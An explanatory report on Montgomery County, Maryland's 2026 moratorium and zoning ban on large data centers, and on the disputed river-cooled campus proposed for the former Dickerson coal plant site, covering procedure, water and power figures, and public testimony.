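# Montgomery County, Maryland's 2026 data center moratorium and the proposed campus at the Dickerson coal plant

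## What did Montgomery County decide, and how does it control land use?

On July 28, 2026, the Montgomery County Council, the elected legislature of a Maryland county just northwest of Washington, D.C., adopted two measures against large data centers. The first is an 18-month moratorium on county permits for them. The second changes the zoning ordinance so that no zone allows them, and it has no end date. The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported that two council committees backed the measures on July 22 and that the full council passed both unanimously. A proposed five-building campus prompted the measures. Atmosphere Data Centers, a California developer, wants to build it on the site of a retired coal-fired power station in Dickerson.

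Montgomery County is Maryland's most populous county, with more than a million residents, most of whom live in the suburbs closer to Washington. Dickerson is a small farming community at the other end of the county, on the Potomac River. Much of the land around it belongs to the Agricultural Reserve, which a 1980 plan set aside for farming and rural open space. A natural gas power plant and a trash incinerator operate near the old coal plant, according to Nature Forward, an environmental group that pressed the county for stricter rules. Loudoun County, Virginia, across the river, is the center of the world's largest cluster of data centers. Developers have also been looking for sites on the Maryland side, and several Maryland counties had already paused construction when Montgomery acted, according to the Washington Examiner's *DMV counties push for pause on data center construction* (2026).

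### What a data center is, and how much power 25 megawatts is

A data center is one or more buildings that house computers for storing, processing and sending data. Training and running AI systems takes thousands of specialized chips working together, so developers now build much larger sites than ordinary websites or company records needed. The computers run day and night and need constant power. They turn nearly all of it into heat, so they also need cooling. Backup generators, usually diesel, take over when the grid fails.

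Sizes vary enormously. Berbert, Govoni and Sharma (2026), in *ZTA 26-01, Commercial Uses*, a report by the county's own planning staff, put the average data center at about 100,000 square feet, roughly a large grocery store. Many are under 20,000 square feet, the size of a drug store, and serve one or a handful of local businesses. The largest, for cloud storage and AI, can exceed a million square feet, like a regional shopping mall. (The planners credited a Google AI search for part of this, one that drew on a regional planning group's report and an IBM article, so these are rough sizes and not a survey.)

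The county already has at least four data centers. Berbert and colleagues found that two occupy parts of office buildings and two have their own buildings, one of 214,000 square feet in Silver Spring and one of about 114,000 square feet in Germantown. All four are close to homes.

The July measures classify data centers by electricity use rather than floor area. They apply to data centers of 25 megawatts or more, a size that officials and campaigners also call "hyperscale". The average American home uses electricity at a rate of a little over one kilowatt, averaged over a year, so a data center running steadily at 25 megawatts uses about as much as 20,000 homes. Atmosphere's planned 360-megawatt campus would be more than 14 times the 25-megawatt threshold.

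### Who decides what

The council has 11 members, seven representing districts and four representing the county at large (Montgomery County Council, 2026). It passes the county's laws and, when sitting as the "District Council", controls its zoning.

The district council is the 11-member Montgomery County Council using zoning power granted by the state. Maryland long ago created a planning area, the Maryland-Washington Regional District, that covers most of Montgomery County and neighboring Prince George's County. State law authorizes each county's district council to adopt and amend the text of its zoning law and the zoning map, a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Maryland Statutes*. Zoning changes therefore follow a different procedure from ordinary county laws. The district excludes some municipalities, including the city of Rockville, that write their own zoning, so a "countywide"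 zoning change does not apply there.

Council committees study a proposal first and may recommend amendments before sending it on, but they cannot enact it. The July measures went to two committees because they were different kinds of measure. *Data Center Legislation*, a July 15 memo to the council by Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles (2026), said the Economic Development Committee would take the moratorium bills and the Planning, Housing and Parks Committee would take the zoning change, both on July 22. Council president Natali Fani-González, vice president Marilyn Balcombe and councilmember Laurie-Anne Sayles sponsored the zoning change.

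On June 12, 2026, County Executive Marc Elrich issued an executive order telling the Department of Permitting Services (DPS) to stop accepting and processing applications for new data centers for six months. The pause covered projects that developers had already proposed, including Dickerson, according to FOX 5 DC's *Montgomery County pausing data center permits for 6 months*. Elrich runs the county's departments and can give them instructions by executive order without a council vote. He can also sign or veto the council's bills. DPS issues building permits and interprets the zoning ordinance, so its staff make the initial decision about which category a proposed building falls into.

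The Planning Board advises the county council and has a professional staff, including the planners who compared data centers with grocery stores. The board must give the council a recommendation before the public hearing on any change to the zoning text, but the council doesn't have to follow it.

A hearing examiner in the county's Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings (OZAH) decides individual cases. The examiner hears evidence from the applicant and the neighbors, then issues a binding decision. OZAH also receives some appeals against the county's own actions. The Banner reported that Atmosphere challenged Elrich's six-month pause there.

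In a January memo included in the Montgomery County Council's *Zoning Text Amendment (ZTA) 26-01, Commercial Uses* (2026), the three sponsors told their colleagues that energy and water use were beyond the scope of the zoning ordinance and needed state action. Both are among residents' greatest concerns. Under an order by Governor Wes Moore, the state has since begun its own review of projects expecting a peak demand of 25 megawatts or more. Local leaders expect that review to inform their decisions but not replace them, according to *'Another piece of the puzzle'* (Barnes, 2026).

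### Permitted, conditional or not allowed

The zoning ordinance divides land into zones and contains a table of land uses. Each row is a use, each column is a zone, and the letter in each cell determines what an owner may do.

Take a tower for broadcasting radio or television. In the heavy industrial zone the cell has a P, for permitted use. The owner still needs a building permit, but nobody has to hold a hearing on whether a tower belongs there. In the Agricultural Reserve zone the cell has a C, for conditional use. Here the owner must apply to the hearing examiner, who holds a public hearing and can refuse, or can approve the tower with conditions attached. In the townhouse zones the cell is blank. A blank means "not allowed", and then there is no application to make, however well the owner designs the tower. (An L, for limited use, falls between P and C: the ordinance allows the use if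 it meets a fixed list of standards.)

Until 2026 this table had no row for data centers. The county treated them as communications facilities, and for Dickerson in 2024 it used the category "cable communications system", whose definition refers to antennas, amplifiers and wires. The sponsors' January memo described communications facilities as conditional in all zones, but the table makes cable communications systems conditional in every zone except one, which is marked P. Either way, a developer could apply to put a data center almost anywhere in the county, including in a residential neighborhood, and the outcome would depend on the hearing examiner.

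The sponsors' January draft would have allowed data centers as a conditional use in the three industrial zones and nowhere else. The July version defines large data centers and does not allow them in any zone. Under the January draft, a company with an industrial site could have applied for approval and perhaps won it. Under the July version, it cannot build a large data center there unless an earlier approval still protects it.

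### Why the council used both a bill and a zoning text amendment

The moratorium is a county law, which the council passed as Expedited Bill 19-26. The zoning ban is a zoning text amendment (ZTA), a change to the wording of the zoning ordinance. The permissive January draft and the July ban are both numbered ZTA 26-01 because the sponsors rewrote their proposal instead of starting a new one.

The council must hold a public hearing on a bill, and residents testified on the moratorium proposals in June, according to WTOP's *Delay, ban or welcome data centers* (2026). An ordinary bill needs six votes. The county executive then has 10 days to approve or veto it, according to the Montgomery County Council's *How a Bill Becomes a Law*, and the council has 60 days to pass it again after a veto.

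Under the county's rules, an expedited bill takes effect on the day it becomes law unless its text sets another date, while an ordinary bill takes effect 91 days after it becomes law. Because the moratorium was expedited, it could take effect as soon as Elrich signed it. An ordinary bill passed on July 28 could not have taken effect before October 27, even if he had signed it the same day.

A ZTA also needs six votes and a public hearing, normally within 60 days of its introduction. The threshold was five votes until the council grew from nine members to 11 in December 2022. The Montgomery County Council's *Zoning Text Amendment (ZTA) 22-11, Technical Corrections* (2023) addressed that change. The executive may send the council a recommendation, as the Planning Board does, but the current ordinance has no step for him to sign or veto the result.

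A state law in the Maryland State Archives' *Session Laws, 1990 Session* (1990) once gave the county executive 10 days to approve or disapprove a change in Montgomery's zoning text. By July 2025 the executive no longer had that power in practice. WTOP's *Montgomery Co. executive slams council over zoning change to allow multi-unit housing* (2025) reported that Elrich, who opposed a ZTA allowing more multi-unit housing along transit corridors, could veto legislation but not zoning amendments. The lack of a veto made little difference for data centers, since Elrich had ordered a pause himself, but it would matter if a future executive and council disagreed about lifting the ban.

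A ZTA takes effect 20 days after adoption unless the council picks another date. Twenty days from July 28 is August 17, the date Nature Forward gives for the zoning ban.

The moratorium stops the county from processing and issuing permits, while the zoning ban prohibits large data centers on all land under the county's zoning. The moratorium expires in early 2028, but the ban remains until at least six council members vote to change it. Fani-González and colleagues described the ban as a "bridge" to a later, fuller set of rules, so they evidently mean to replace it, though the council has no deadline for doing so.

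### Timeline

- 2020–2022: The power company GenOn announces in 2020 that it will retire the Dickerson coal plant, which opened in 1959. The plant has closed fully by 2022, and Terra Energy acquires the site.
- 2024: Terra Energy wins county approval for a two-building data center there.
- January 20, 2026: Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles introduce the January draft, which would allow data centers in industrial zones after case-by-case review.
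- May 2026: Atmosphere files a new application, now for five buildings.
- June 12, 2026: Elrich signs the executive order that pauses data center permits for six months.
- July 15, 2026: The sponsors of the January draft announce that they will turn it into a ban on large data centers.
- July 22, 2026: Two council committees back the 18-month moratorium and the zoning ban.
- July 28, 2026: The full council adopts both.
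- August 17, 2026: The zoning ban takes effect.
- September 30, 2026: Barnes reports that the Dickerson proposal is on hold and that Governor Moore has ordered a state review of large data centers.
- November 12–13, 2026: The dates the county had set for a public hearing on Atmosphere's five-building plan, according to Nature Forward.
- December 2026: Elrich's six-month pause would have run out on the 12th. The moratorium that replaced it lasts until early 2028, according to Montgomery Community Media's *Montgomery County pauses new data centers for 18 months*.

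## What would be built at the former Dickerson coal plant?

The Potomac Electric Power Company, or Pepco, opened the Dickerson power station in September 1959 to supply Washington and most of Montgomery and Prince George's counties. It sold the plant in December 2000 to Mirant, which GenOn later acquired, according to Potomac River Guide. The guide gives the plant's capacity as 853 megawatts, while Nature Forward's figure of 588 covers only the three coal units. Gas turbines probably account for most of the difference. A gas turbine plant still stands on the site under another owner, Rockland Capital.

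In 2016 GenOn agreed to pay more than $2 million for penalties and environmental projects after the state complained that Dickerson and another coal plant were illegally polluting the Potomac and Patuxent rivers with nitrogen. In 2020 GenOn announced it would retire Dickerson, blaming poor economic conditions and the cost of complying with environmental rules. Terra Energy then bought the site.

### What the coal plant left behind

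A data center needs heavy power lines to bring in electricity, just as a coal plant needs them to send it out. Terra's 758-acre tract still has FirstEnergy transmission lines and Pepco substations. It also has an intake that draws water from the Potomac and an outlet that returns it. Without these, a developer would have to build both on a riverbank beside the C&O Canal and National Park Service land.

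The middle of the tract is in the heavy industrial zone, which allows buildings up to 70 feet tall and sets no limit on how much of the lot they cover. Forest surrounds it, and the nearest house is almost half a mile from the proposed data centers. Atmosphere plans to connect to QLoop, a fiber-optic network under construction for the Quantum Frederick project to the north. The data centers of Ashburn, Virginia, are 11 miles away, according to Bisnow's *Next Door To Data Center Alley*.

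### The five-building plan

Atmosphere filed its current plan in May 2026 through an affiliate, Atmosphere DC Dickerson Property Owner. The *Petitioner's Statement in Support of Application and Statement of Operations* proposes five data centers on about 110 acres of Terra's tract, with offices, storage buildings and 284 parking spaces. The data centers would look like warehouses and be up to 65 feet tall. The site would run around the clock and employ about 250 people, with no more than 85 there at a time. Atmosphere intends to build everything in one phase.

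A well would supply drinking water, a small treatment plant would handle wastewater, and the Potomac would supply cooling water. Atmosphere would build a substation on the campus and pay FirstEnergy to build a switchyard that would connect the campus to the existing transmission lines. The switchyard would stand on Terra's agricultural land, but all the data centers would be on industrial land. A map attached to the petition marks the old coal plant as separate from the campus. Terra told the county in 2024 that it would remove the plant and its smokestack.

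The 2026 plan is smaller in one respect than the one the county approved in 2024. The Montgomery County Office of Zoning and Administrative Hearings' *Hearing Examiner's Report and Decision*, which approved the 2024 plan, lists seven data centers, two on one part of the site and five on another, though Nature Forward describes that plan as a two-building data center. Terra also planned a large battery installation, which the German energy company RWE is now developing separately on the same tract, The Banner reported.

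Atmosphere has never completed a data center. Bisnow reported that the company has others planned in Moncks Corner, South Carolina; Kansas City, Missouri; and Nashville. Atmosphere calls its projects the "greenest and most energy-efficient data centers on Earth", but nobody can check that claim against a working building yet. It doesn't own the Dickerson land, but in the petition it calls itself the contract purchaser, meaning it has agreed to buy the 110 acres from Terra.

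### Why the power figures differ

Bisnow put the campus's power at 300 megawatts early in 2026, and Nature Forward later put it at 360. The petition gives no figure in megawatts. The plan may have grown between the two reports, or the 300 megawatts may be for the computers alone and the 360 may include cooling and other equipment, for which an extra 20% would be ordinary. At full load the campus would use more than half as much electricity as the old coal units could produce.

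### Why the water figures differ

The water figures come from two different filings, and people often quote a maximum from one against an average from the other.

The figure of 2 million gallons comes from Atmosphere's 2025 application to the state for permission to take water from the river. Maryland Department of the Environment's *Subscription List* (2025) gives the request as a yearly average of 200,000 gallons a day, with a maximum of 2,001,600 gallons on any one day. In the 2026 petition, Atmosphere cites a February 2026 study by its consultant, GAI, that gives an average of 69,300 gallons a day and a design maximum of 500,000. Some people in the public debate have described the 2 million gallons as daily use, though it was a limit for the busiest day. Beverly Jernberg (2026), a county resident, told the council that the project "will use 2 million gallons of the Potomac per day".

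Opponents have used less reliable numbers. In 2024 the Montgomery Countryside Alliance, a local conservation group, cited an estimate in its *Terra Energy Data Center Proposal* that each of 300 data centers in Northern Virginia uses 5 million gallons of water a day. That is hard to believe, because together they would need 1.5 billion gallons a day, about a fifth of the Potomac's average flow.

Atmosphere doesn't explain in the petition why its average figure fell by 65% and its maximum by 75%. Going from seven buildings to five would account for a cut of less than 30%, even if the 2025 application assumed all seven, so a change in the cooling design seems a more likely reason. No figure binds the company until the state issues a permit that sets a limit, and the state warned in its 2025 notice that projects can change significantly during review.

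### What happens to the river water

Atmosphere's petition does not describe the cooling equipment in detail, but river-cooled data centers commonly work like this:

1. Pumps draw in river water, and filters remove the silt.
2. The water passes through a heat exchanger, where it picks up heat from a separate, sealed loop of liquid that runs past the computers. The two liquids never mix.
3. Some of the warmed river water evaporates in a cooling tower and carries heat into the air.
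4. Salts build up in the water that remains, so the operator drains some of it back to the river and draws in fresh water.

The returned water would still be warmer than when it was withdrawn, and it may contain treatment chemicals. According to Montgomery Countryside Alliance's *Take Action* (2026), Atmosphere would treat the water with bleach for many months of the year and neutralize it before returning it.

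Water consumption is the part of the water withdrawn that doesn't return to the river, mostly because it evaporates. It matters more than total withdrawal to people and wildlife downstream, particularly on a stretch of river that the tide doesn't refill. Atmosphere estimates that 67% of the water would evaporate, according to Action Network's *Data Centers in MoCo*, a letter-writing campaign against the project. That share is believable, since Maryland Department of Natural Resources' *Surface Water Withdrawals and Consumption* (2024) puts evaporation from power plants' cooling towers at 50% to 80%.

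The coal plant drew water from the river, ran it through once and returned nearly all of it warm. Atmosphere's chief executive, Chuck McBride, told Bisnow that the campus's 500,000-gallon daily maximum is "over 800 times less" than the coal plant's withdrawal, which puts that withdrawal at about 400 million gallons a day. But plants of this type consume only 0.5% to 0.6% of what they discharge, through extra evaporation from the warmed river, so McBride's comparison makes the difference in consumption look much larger than it is.

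The table applies those percentages to each withdrawal figure. It includes the county's trash incinerator next door, which also cools with Potomac water.

| Gallons a day | Withdrawn | Consumed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant, from McBride's ratio | 400 million | 2.0–2.4 million |
| County incinerator, 2022 average | 1.13 million | 700,000 |
| Atmosphere's 2025 application, maximum | 2,001,600 | 1.3 million |
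| Atmosphere's 2025 application, average | 200,000 | 134,000 |
| Atmosphere's 2026 petition, maximum | 500,000 | 335,000 |
| Atmosphere's 2026 petition, average | 69,300 | 46,000 |

At its 2026 maximum, then, the campus would consume about a sixth or a seventh as much water as the coal plant, rather than an eight-hundredth. It would still be a large improvement. On an average day the campus would consume far less than the incinerator does. (The 67% may belong to the 2025 design, so the last two estimates are less certain.)

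The Potomac carries about 7 billion gallons a day on average, and even 2 million is a tiny part of that. But the river carries less in a dry summer. John Stinson (2026), who fishes at Dickerson, told the council that the river there is often shallow enough to wade, and that taking cooling water from it could be catastrophic for fish. ICPRB, the interstate commission for the river, reports in *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026) that data centers are multiplying across the basin and can use a lot of water for cooling.

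### Does the petition's water figure make sense?

The figure of 69,300 gallons looks low for a water-cooled campus of this size. At full load, a 300-megawatt campus would have to get rid of about 7.2 million kilowatt-hours of heat a day. Evaporating a gallon of water removes roughly 2.5 kilowatt-hours, so evaporating all 69,300 gallons would remove less than 3% of the heat, and evaporating 500,000 gallons would remove less than a fifth. Warming river water and sending it back removes much less heat per gallon than evaporating it.

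So unless the campus runs far below its reported power, most of its heat would have to leave through the air, probably from sealed loops cooled by fans outside the buildings. This would be good for the river, but large fans are noisy and could bother the neighbors.

Atmosphere's application to return water to the river, which Montgomery Countryside Alliance received in July 2026, lists an average discharge of 443,000 gallons a day. The campus can't return that much on average if it takes only 69,300 gallons a day. The discharge figure may describe days of heavy use, include water from other sources, or come from a different version of the design.

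The alliance asked how there could be any such discharge when the cooling water is supposed to be in a closed loop. Both are possible, because the closed loop inside the buildings can pass its heat to river water outside the loop. But the closed loop doesn't explain the size of the discharge.

The alliance also asked how warm the returned water would be, and pointed to fish kills in hot river water that same month. The petition gives no discharge temperature. Since 443,000 gallons is about a tenth of a percent of what the coal plant took in, the campus would almost certainly return far less heat overall. Fish near the outlet could still be at risk during a drought, depending on how hot the discharge is and how much river water is available to dilute it.

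### Where the state permits stand

Atmosphere needs one state permit to take water and another to return it. The first was still under review when the company filed its petition in May 2026. Atmosphere expects that permit to limit the withdrawals and the temperature of the discharge. Atmosphere also repeats a statement by GAI, a consultant, that the state considers the amounts negligible, but the state had not yet ruled.

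The state scheduled an online public meeting about the discharge permit for August 5. Maryland takes questions at an early meeting, publishes a tentative decision and then holds a hearing if someone requests one. In late November, the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Public Meetings for select Discharge/NPDES Permits* listed no upcoming meeting or hearing for Dickerson, so the application was apparently still waiting for a decision.

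### Noise and backup generators

Atmosphere argues in its petition that noise won't be a problem, because the buildings would be about 2,500 feet from the nearest home and water cooling is quieter than air cooling. It submitted a noise study by the consultancy Ramboll and promises to meet the county's noise ordinance.

The distance is an advantage, but the argument about water cooling is weaker because the stated amount of water could remove so little heat. At the 2024 hearing, Terra's vice president, Jeffrey Ferrel, testified that a liquid-cooled data center might be inaudible from 40 feet away but an air-cooled one would be louder. The hearing examiner thought the county's planners had assumed air cooling, and she required a further review if the developer chose liquid. A noise study is useful only if it models the cooling system the company actually installs, including the fans on a hot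 night.

Action Network's letter claims that infrasound, which is sound too low in pitch for people to hear, can travel up to five miles from data centers and cause vertigo, nausea and poor sleep. It also claims that Atmosphere considers a vibration study unnecessary. The health claims are the campaign's own, and the campaign offers no measurements from a comparable site.

Atmosphere proposes diesel generators to back up the computers and cooling during power failures, with smaller ones for lighting and other building systems. It says diesel is the most reliable way to supply a lot of power instantly. The larger generators would have soot filters and selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The 2024 approval allows generators only for emergencies, so Atmosphere couldn't use them to make up for a shortage of grid power.

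The petition doesn't give the number of generators. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Final Determination Concerning a Permit-to-Construct Application* describes a larger campus in neighboring Frederick County with 168 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each. With generators of that size, Dickerson would need 100 to 120 to cover its whole load, not counting spares.

Operators also have to run generators regularly to test them. During the state's review of a Frederick campus, a public commenter said that catalytic systems need 15 to 20 minutes to warm up, while weekly tests last only five or ten (Maryland Department of the Environment, 2026). If that is right, the nitrogen oxide controls would do little during most tests. Atmosphere would need a state air permit for the generators. According to Maryland Department of the Environment's *Data Centers*, such permits limit how long and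 how hard generators can run.

### An engineer's doubts

Richard Thoms, a retired engineer who lives about four miles from the site, gave the most detailed criticism of the design in *written testimony regarding ZTA 26–01*. He told the council that he had worked on industrial cooling for 36 years, the last ten supplying equipment for large data centers. He was less worried about noise than many of his neighbors were, because engineers know how to reduce it, but he argued that damage to drinking water could be irreversible.

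Thoms asked whether the river would be cool enough and high enough to cool the campus in September or during a summer drought, especially once data centers upstream in Adamstown are running at full scale. He also asked where the operator would put its filter sludge and whether reservoirs would have to release more water to keep the river flowing.

Thoms was also concerned about the liquid in the sealed loop. Data centers typically use ethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze, because it transfers heat better than the safer alternative. They also install a second set of pipes in case the first fails. Thoms estimated that each building would need several tanker trucks of ethylene glycol. It would sit above the aquifer that supplies his household, livestock and orchard, and upstream of an intake for the region's drinking water.

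Thoms gathered from Atmosphere's website that air-cooled chillers on the roofs would take over if the river cooling system failed. He estimated that these need about 50% more backup electricity than water-cooled chillers, and so more diesel generators. But water-cooled chillers would need another source of water, and he asked whether it would be the public supply or the aquifer.

Thoms was describing normal industry practice, not a design he had seen. He complained that neither Terra nor Atmosphere had supplied verifiable data. Atmosphere's petition came with noise and water studies, but it still omits the type of coolant, the number of generators and the total power. Steven Findlay, a board member of the Sugarloaf Citizens Association, a local group, raised some of the same questions in September 2026, telling Barnes that residents wanted to know how much power the campus would use and where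 it would come from. They were also worried about construction traffic. Atmosphere's estimate of fewer than 50 extra trips at peak hours covers only the finished campus.

Thoms also objected to Atmosphere itself because he thought a company that had never built a data center would be unable to pay for a serious accident. He suggested making it post a bond. He dismissed the fear that strict rules would drive Atmosphere away and cost the county its chance at the tax revenue, arguing that the site's industrial zoning and fiber connection would attract a more experienced developer.

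## How did opposition to the project lead to rival proposals for a pause?

Two local groups led the opposition. The Montgomery Countryside Alliance, which has a staff of two and defends the Agricultural Reserve, was already warning about Terra's data center plan in 2024. The Sugarloaf Citizens Association is a civic and environmental group in Dickerson, and many of its members live within 10 miles of the site.

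In a February 2026 letter to the council, the Sugarloaf Citizens Association (2026) called the January draft "a start" and asked for tougher terms, including 50 hours of backup power from batteries or something similar, with diesel only as a second resort. It didn't ask the council to keep data centers out of Dickerson. Its main worry was that Atmosphere would escape the new rules because Terra had won approval in 2024. Steven Findlay, who signed the letter as the group's president, argued that the two plans were too different for that. Terra had agreed to have no diesel generators, he wrote, and Atmosphere's plan included them. (The 2024 approval does allow generators for emergencies, so Terra's promise may have been informal, or it may have covered only diesel.)

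### Residents start asking for a moratorium

The dispute spread to the rest of the county on February 3, 2026, when Elrich held a public forum on data centers in Rockville. Between 100 and 150 people came and 187 more attended online, according to two of his staff, Kogel-Smucker and Hartman-Espada (2026), in *Summary*. Speakers raised utility bills most often. They also doubted that many jobs would last beyond construction, and complained that nondisclosure agreements hid important information from the public. Some feared that companies would use the data centers to help federal agents monitor immigrants. Several wanted a temporary moratorium, and some specifically wanted it to cover Dickerson.

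Opponents were the majority at the forum, but some speakers pointed out that data centers pay for schools in Loudoun County. According to WTOP's *Data centers declared ‘a terrible idea’ at Montgomery County forum* (2026), Mikey Stotz, a resident, compared the opposition to earlier fights over cell towers and wineries, which came anyway. He thought resisting all change would only make the result slower, costlier and more damaging.

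Elrich told a reporter around the same time that he might ask the council for a six-month pause, which surprised his staff. He wanted to prevent companies from rushing through approval before the county had stricter rules, and to stop Dickerson's remaining approvals too. The Banner reported that Fani-González had made clear she wouldn't support a moratorium. Three weeks later, Elrich still hadn't sent the council a request.

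The council's February 24 hearing covered the January draft and a bill to create a task force, but people kept bringing up a moratorium. Doug Siglin, a volunteer with the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, said data centers might be inevitable but were "coming at us way too fast" (Ryan, 2026, *‘Coming at us way too fast’*).

Montgomery County Council's *Public Testimony* (2026) lists 217 written submissions on the January draft, including some that arrived after the hearing. That is a lot for a change to the zoning text, but the list isn't limited to opponents and includes the Chamber of Commerce, the Maryland Tech Council and Atmosphere.

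### Atmosphere's case

Scott Wallace, a lawyer for Atmosphere, told the council in February that a moratorium would "significantly delay and quite possibly derail the project". He said the site's industrial surroundings and distance from homes made a moratorium unnecessary. He also said it would be unfair, because the 2024 approval was still in effect and Atmosphere had been following the county's existing rules since then. Atmosphere had submitted an application for its own design to county planners in December 2025, five months before its May petition.

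Atmosphere supported the January draft but wanted some changes. In a letter after the hearing, Wallace and Cirner (2026) asked the council to allow chain-link fences out of public view and to let the company keep security lights on all night. More importantly, they asked that compliance with existing county, state and federal laws be enough to protect rivers, wetlands and other sensitive areas. The draft would have required developers to avoid harming these areas or to minimize harm "to the maximum extent practicable".

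The lawyers argued that the draft's wording gave the hearing examiner no clear standard to apply. The complaint is reasonable, but a company has to obey existing laws anyway, so the change would have removed most of the sentence's extra protection.

### The task force loses in committee

Councilmember Evan Glass had introduced the task force bill, Bill 4-26, on January 20, the same day the January draft appeared. He said he hadn't known the zoning change was coming. His bill would have created a temporary 15-member group to study how data centers affect the environment, energy demand, and racial equity and social justice. The group would have had 12 months from its first meeting to publish a final report, according to Montgomery County (2026).

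Even the groups that wanted more study had doubts about the task force. Karen Metchis of the Sierra Club said the task force's membership leaned heavily toward industry. The Sugarloaf group saw no strong reason for a task force but didn't object to one. The CCAN Action Fund (2026), the political arm of the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, wanted the council to pass the bill only if it also required the task force to report on the county's climate goals.

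On March 9, two council committees rejected the bill 3–2 in a joint meeting. Fani-González, Balcombe and Sayles, the three sponsors of the January draft, voted against the bill, and Glass and Kate Stewart voted for it, according to MyMCMedia's *Montgomery County council data center task force fails committee vote*. MoCo Monitor's *County Committees Vote Against Data Center Task Force Bill* (2026) summarizes a county energy newsletter that gave the same count.

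Fani-González said the council was already waiting for a state study of data centers and didn't need a task force as well. Balcombe thought the people who would serve on one were already involved, and that the zoning change would determine how the county went forward. Glass replied that without a study the county might miss its climate goals.

The vote left opponents without a county study while the zoning change to allow data centers in industrial areas was still moving forward. A moratorium was the obvious next request. Later in March, Councilmember Will Jawando told a CCAN Action Fund rally that he would propose a two-year moratorium.

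The January draft's sponsors tried to address some of the objections with amendments in April. The amendments would have required developers to show how they would minimize water use and obtain 100% clean energy, The Banner reported.

### Two bills, and an argument over Dickerson

Glass introduced Expedited Bill 19-26 on May 5, proposing a six-month moratorium on new data center permits. A week later, Jawando introduced Expedited Bill 24-26, which would have stopped DPS from issuing data center building permits for two years from the day the bill took effect, according to MoCo Monitor's *Two-Year Data Center Building Permit Moratorium Introduced* (2026). Council members with similar ideas usually combine their bills. Neither bill had a cosponsor at first, although Kristin Mink later joined Jawando's.

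Supporters of Jawando's bill said the important difference between the two bills was whether they covered Dickerson. Cheryl Gannon, speaking for an umbrella organization of neighborhood associations, told the council that Glass's bill "carves out an exception for the Dickerson site" and also opposed it for its short length (Gannon, 2026, *Testimony of the Montgomery County Civic Federation*). MoCo Monitor's summary of Jawando's announcement, *Council Hearing Set on Two-Year Data Center Permit Moratorium* (2026), likewise describes his bill as the only one of the two that would cover Dickerson.

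Glass had presented his bill quite differently. *'The urgency is real'*, a news article he reposted on his website, describes the bill as pausing projects "including a project in Dickerson" and gives the Dickerson campus as a main reason for it. The Banner found no major difference between the two bills except their length.

In May, MyMCMedia (2026) reported that Glass planned to try to make the restrictions retroactive so that they would apply to the Dickerson project. He wouldn't have needed to do that if his bill had clearly covered the project already, so Gannon was probably right that the first version left a gap, or at least a serious doubt. Atmosphere didn't yet have the building permits it needed, which may explain why some people thought a ban on new permits would cover the campus anyway.

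### The June primary

Glass and Jawando were also running against each other for county executive, in a race that included Councilmember Andrew Friedson and two other candidates. The Democratic primary, which usually decides the election in this heavily Democratic county, was on June 23. Term limits prevented Elrich from running again, and he had endorsed Jawando.

Tom Clark, political director of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, whose members build data centers, accused the council of playing politics. Clark (2026) told the council that Glass's bill "has primary day, June 23rd, written all over it" and that whoever proposed it was either looking for last-minute votes or hadn't paid attention to the world for ten years.

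Glass had already defended his timing, though against his rivals rather than the union. On June 12, Elrich signed the executive order for a six-month pause at an event where Jawando spoke and Glass didn't. Glass noted in a statement that the council had rejected his task force and that nobody had cosponsored his own six-month bill. "I didn't wait until days before an election to do what was right," he said, as MyMCMedia reported. Jawando had defended his bill on its merits at the March rally, where he said demand for data centers would still be there in two years, but the county couldn't get clean water back once it was gone.

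The record partly supports both men. Glass had proposed a study in January and Jawando had promised a moratorium in March, so neither took up the issue only in the last weeks of the campaign. But less than two months before the primary, which Jawando won, they introduced separate bills a week apart when they could have written one together. The election probably explains the rivalry better than it explains the demand for a pause, which residents had been making since February.

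The executive order also changed the debate in the council. Fani-González had opposed a moratorium in February, but she welcomed Elrich's because it gave the council time to finish the zoning change. Some opponents feared that the council could use the six months to pass zoning rules that let data centers in. In *Advocates, Residents Packed Hearing to Support 2-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026), Food & Water Watch, a national environmental group that campaigns for moratoriums, gives this risk as a reason for the council to pass its own moratorium.

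### The hearing on June 16

On June 16, a week before the primary, the council heard 80 speakers on the two bills, and it accepted written testimony until June 26, according to the Montgomery Countryside Alliance. The alliance had organized with the Sierra Club, the county's Democratic Socialists of America and other groups to fill the hearing room.

By then the alliance was on bad terms with the developer, Atmosphere. The alliance said that Atmosphere's chief executive had told it to "back down ASAP" and had accused it of being funded by the Chinese Communist Party. The group replied that it relies entirely on local donors.

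Caroline Taylor, who spoke for the alliance, argued that the council needed its own pause because an executive order controls only the executive's departments. She called six months "a blink of an eye" for a legislature. In *Testimony*, Taylor (2026) also suggested that the sponsors of the two rival bills write a single one in committee, with a list of work to complete and permission to finish early. She thought the council should reconsider a task force as well.

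The county was reviewing Dickerson under rules for cable communications, and Gannon wanted it to write rules for data centers before it issued any permits. She listed questions that no independent party had answered publicly, such as how much electricity the campus would use and who would pay for the fire department to prepare for a battery fire. She also said Dickerson might not be the last, because a large private site in Germantown was on the market as a possible data center. Leslie Saville, a retired county planner, had read Atmosphere's application and concluded that the county wasn't ready to assess or manage the harms. She warned that the noise ordinance didn't capture some of the noise that data centers make.

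Thoms, the retired cooling engineer, objected to Atmosphere's use of nondisclosure agreements. He concluded that they did more to limit the permit process than to protect trade secrets, because the company would eventually have to show its design to contractors so they could bid.

Opponents of a moratorium mostly wanted to regulate data centers through the January draft instead. The Greater Capital Area Association of Realtors (GCAAR), which represents 11,000 people in real estate, said that the draft's sponsors had studied other places' rules and already offered amendments, and that the council could vote the draft down if it didn't like the result. GCAAR's *Testimony of the Greater Capital Area Association of REALTORS* (2026) compares a data center moratorium to the county's old moratorium on housing in areas where growth had outrun public services. The Realtors blame that policy for worsening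 the housing shortage, and the council repealed it unanimously in 2020. The comparison has limits, since the housing policy restricted construction for decades and both data center bills had an end date. But a council can extend a pause, so the concern has some basis.

Esther Wells, a lifelong resident, thought that a two-year wait would make the county "less competitive" and that officials would learn nothing new from it, because neighboring counties had already shown what works. She pointed out that all 35 of the county's state legislators had voted for a 2024 law to speed up infrastructure for data centers. But a legislator can want faster state permits and still want counties to decide where the buildings go.

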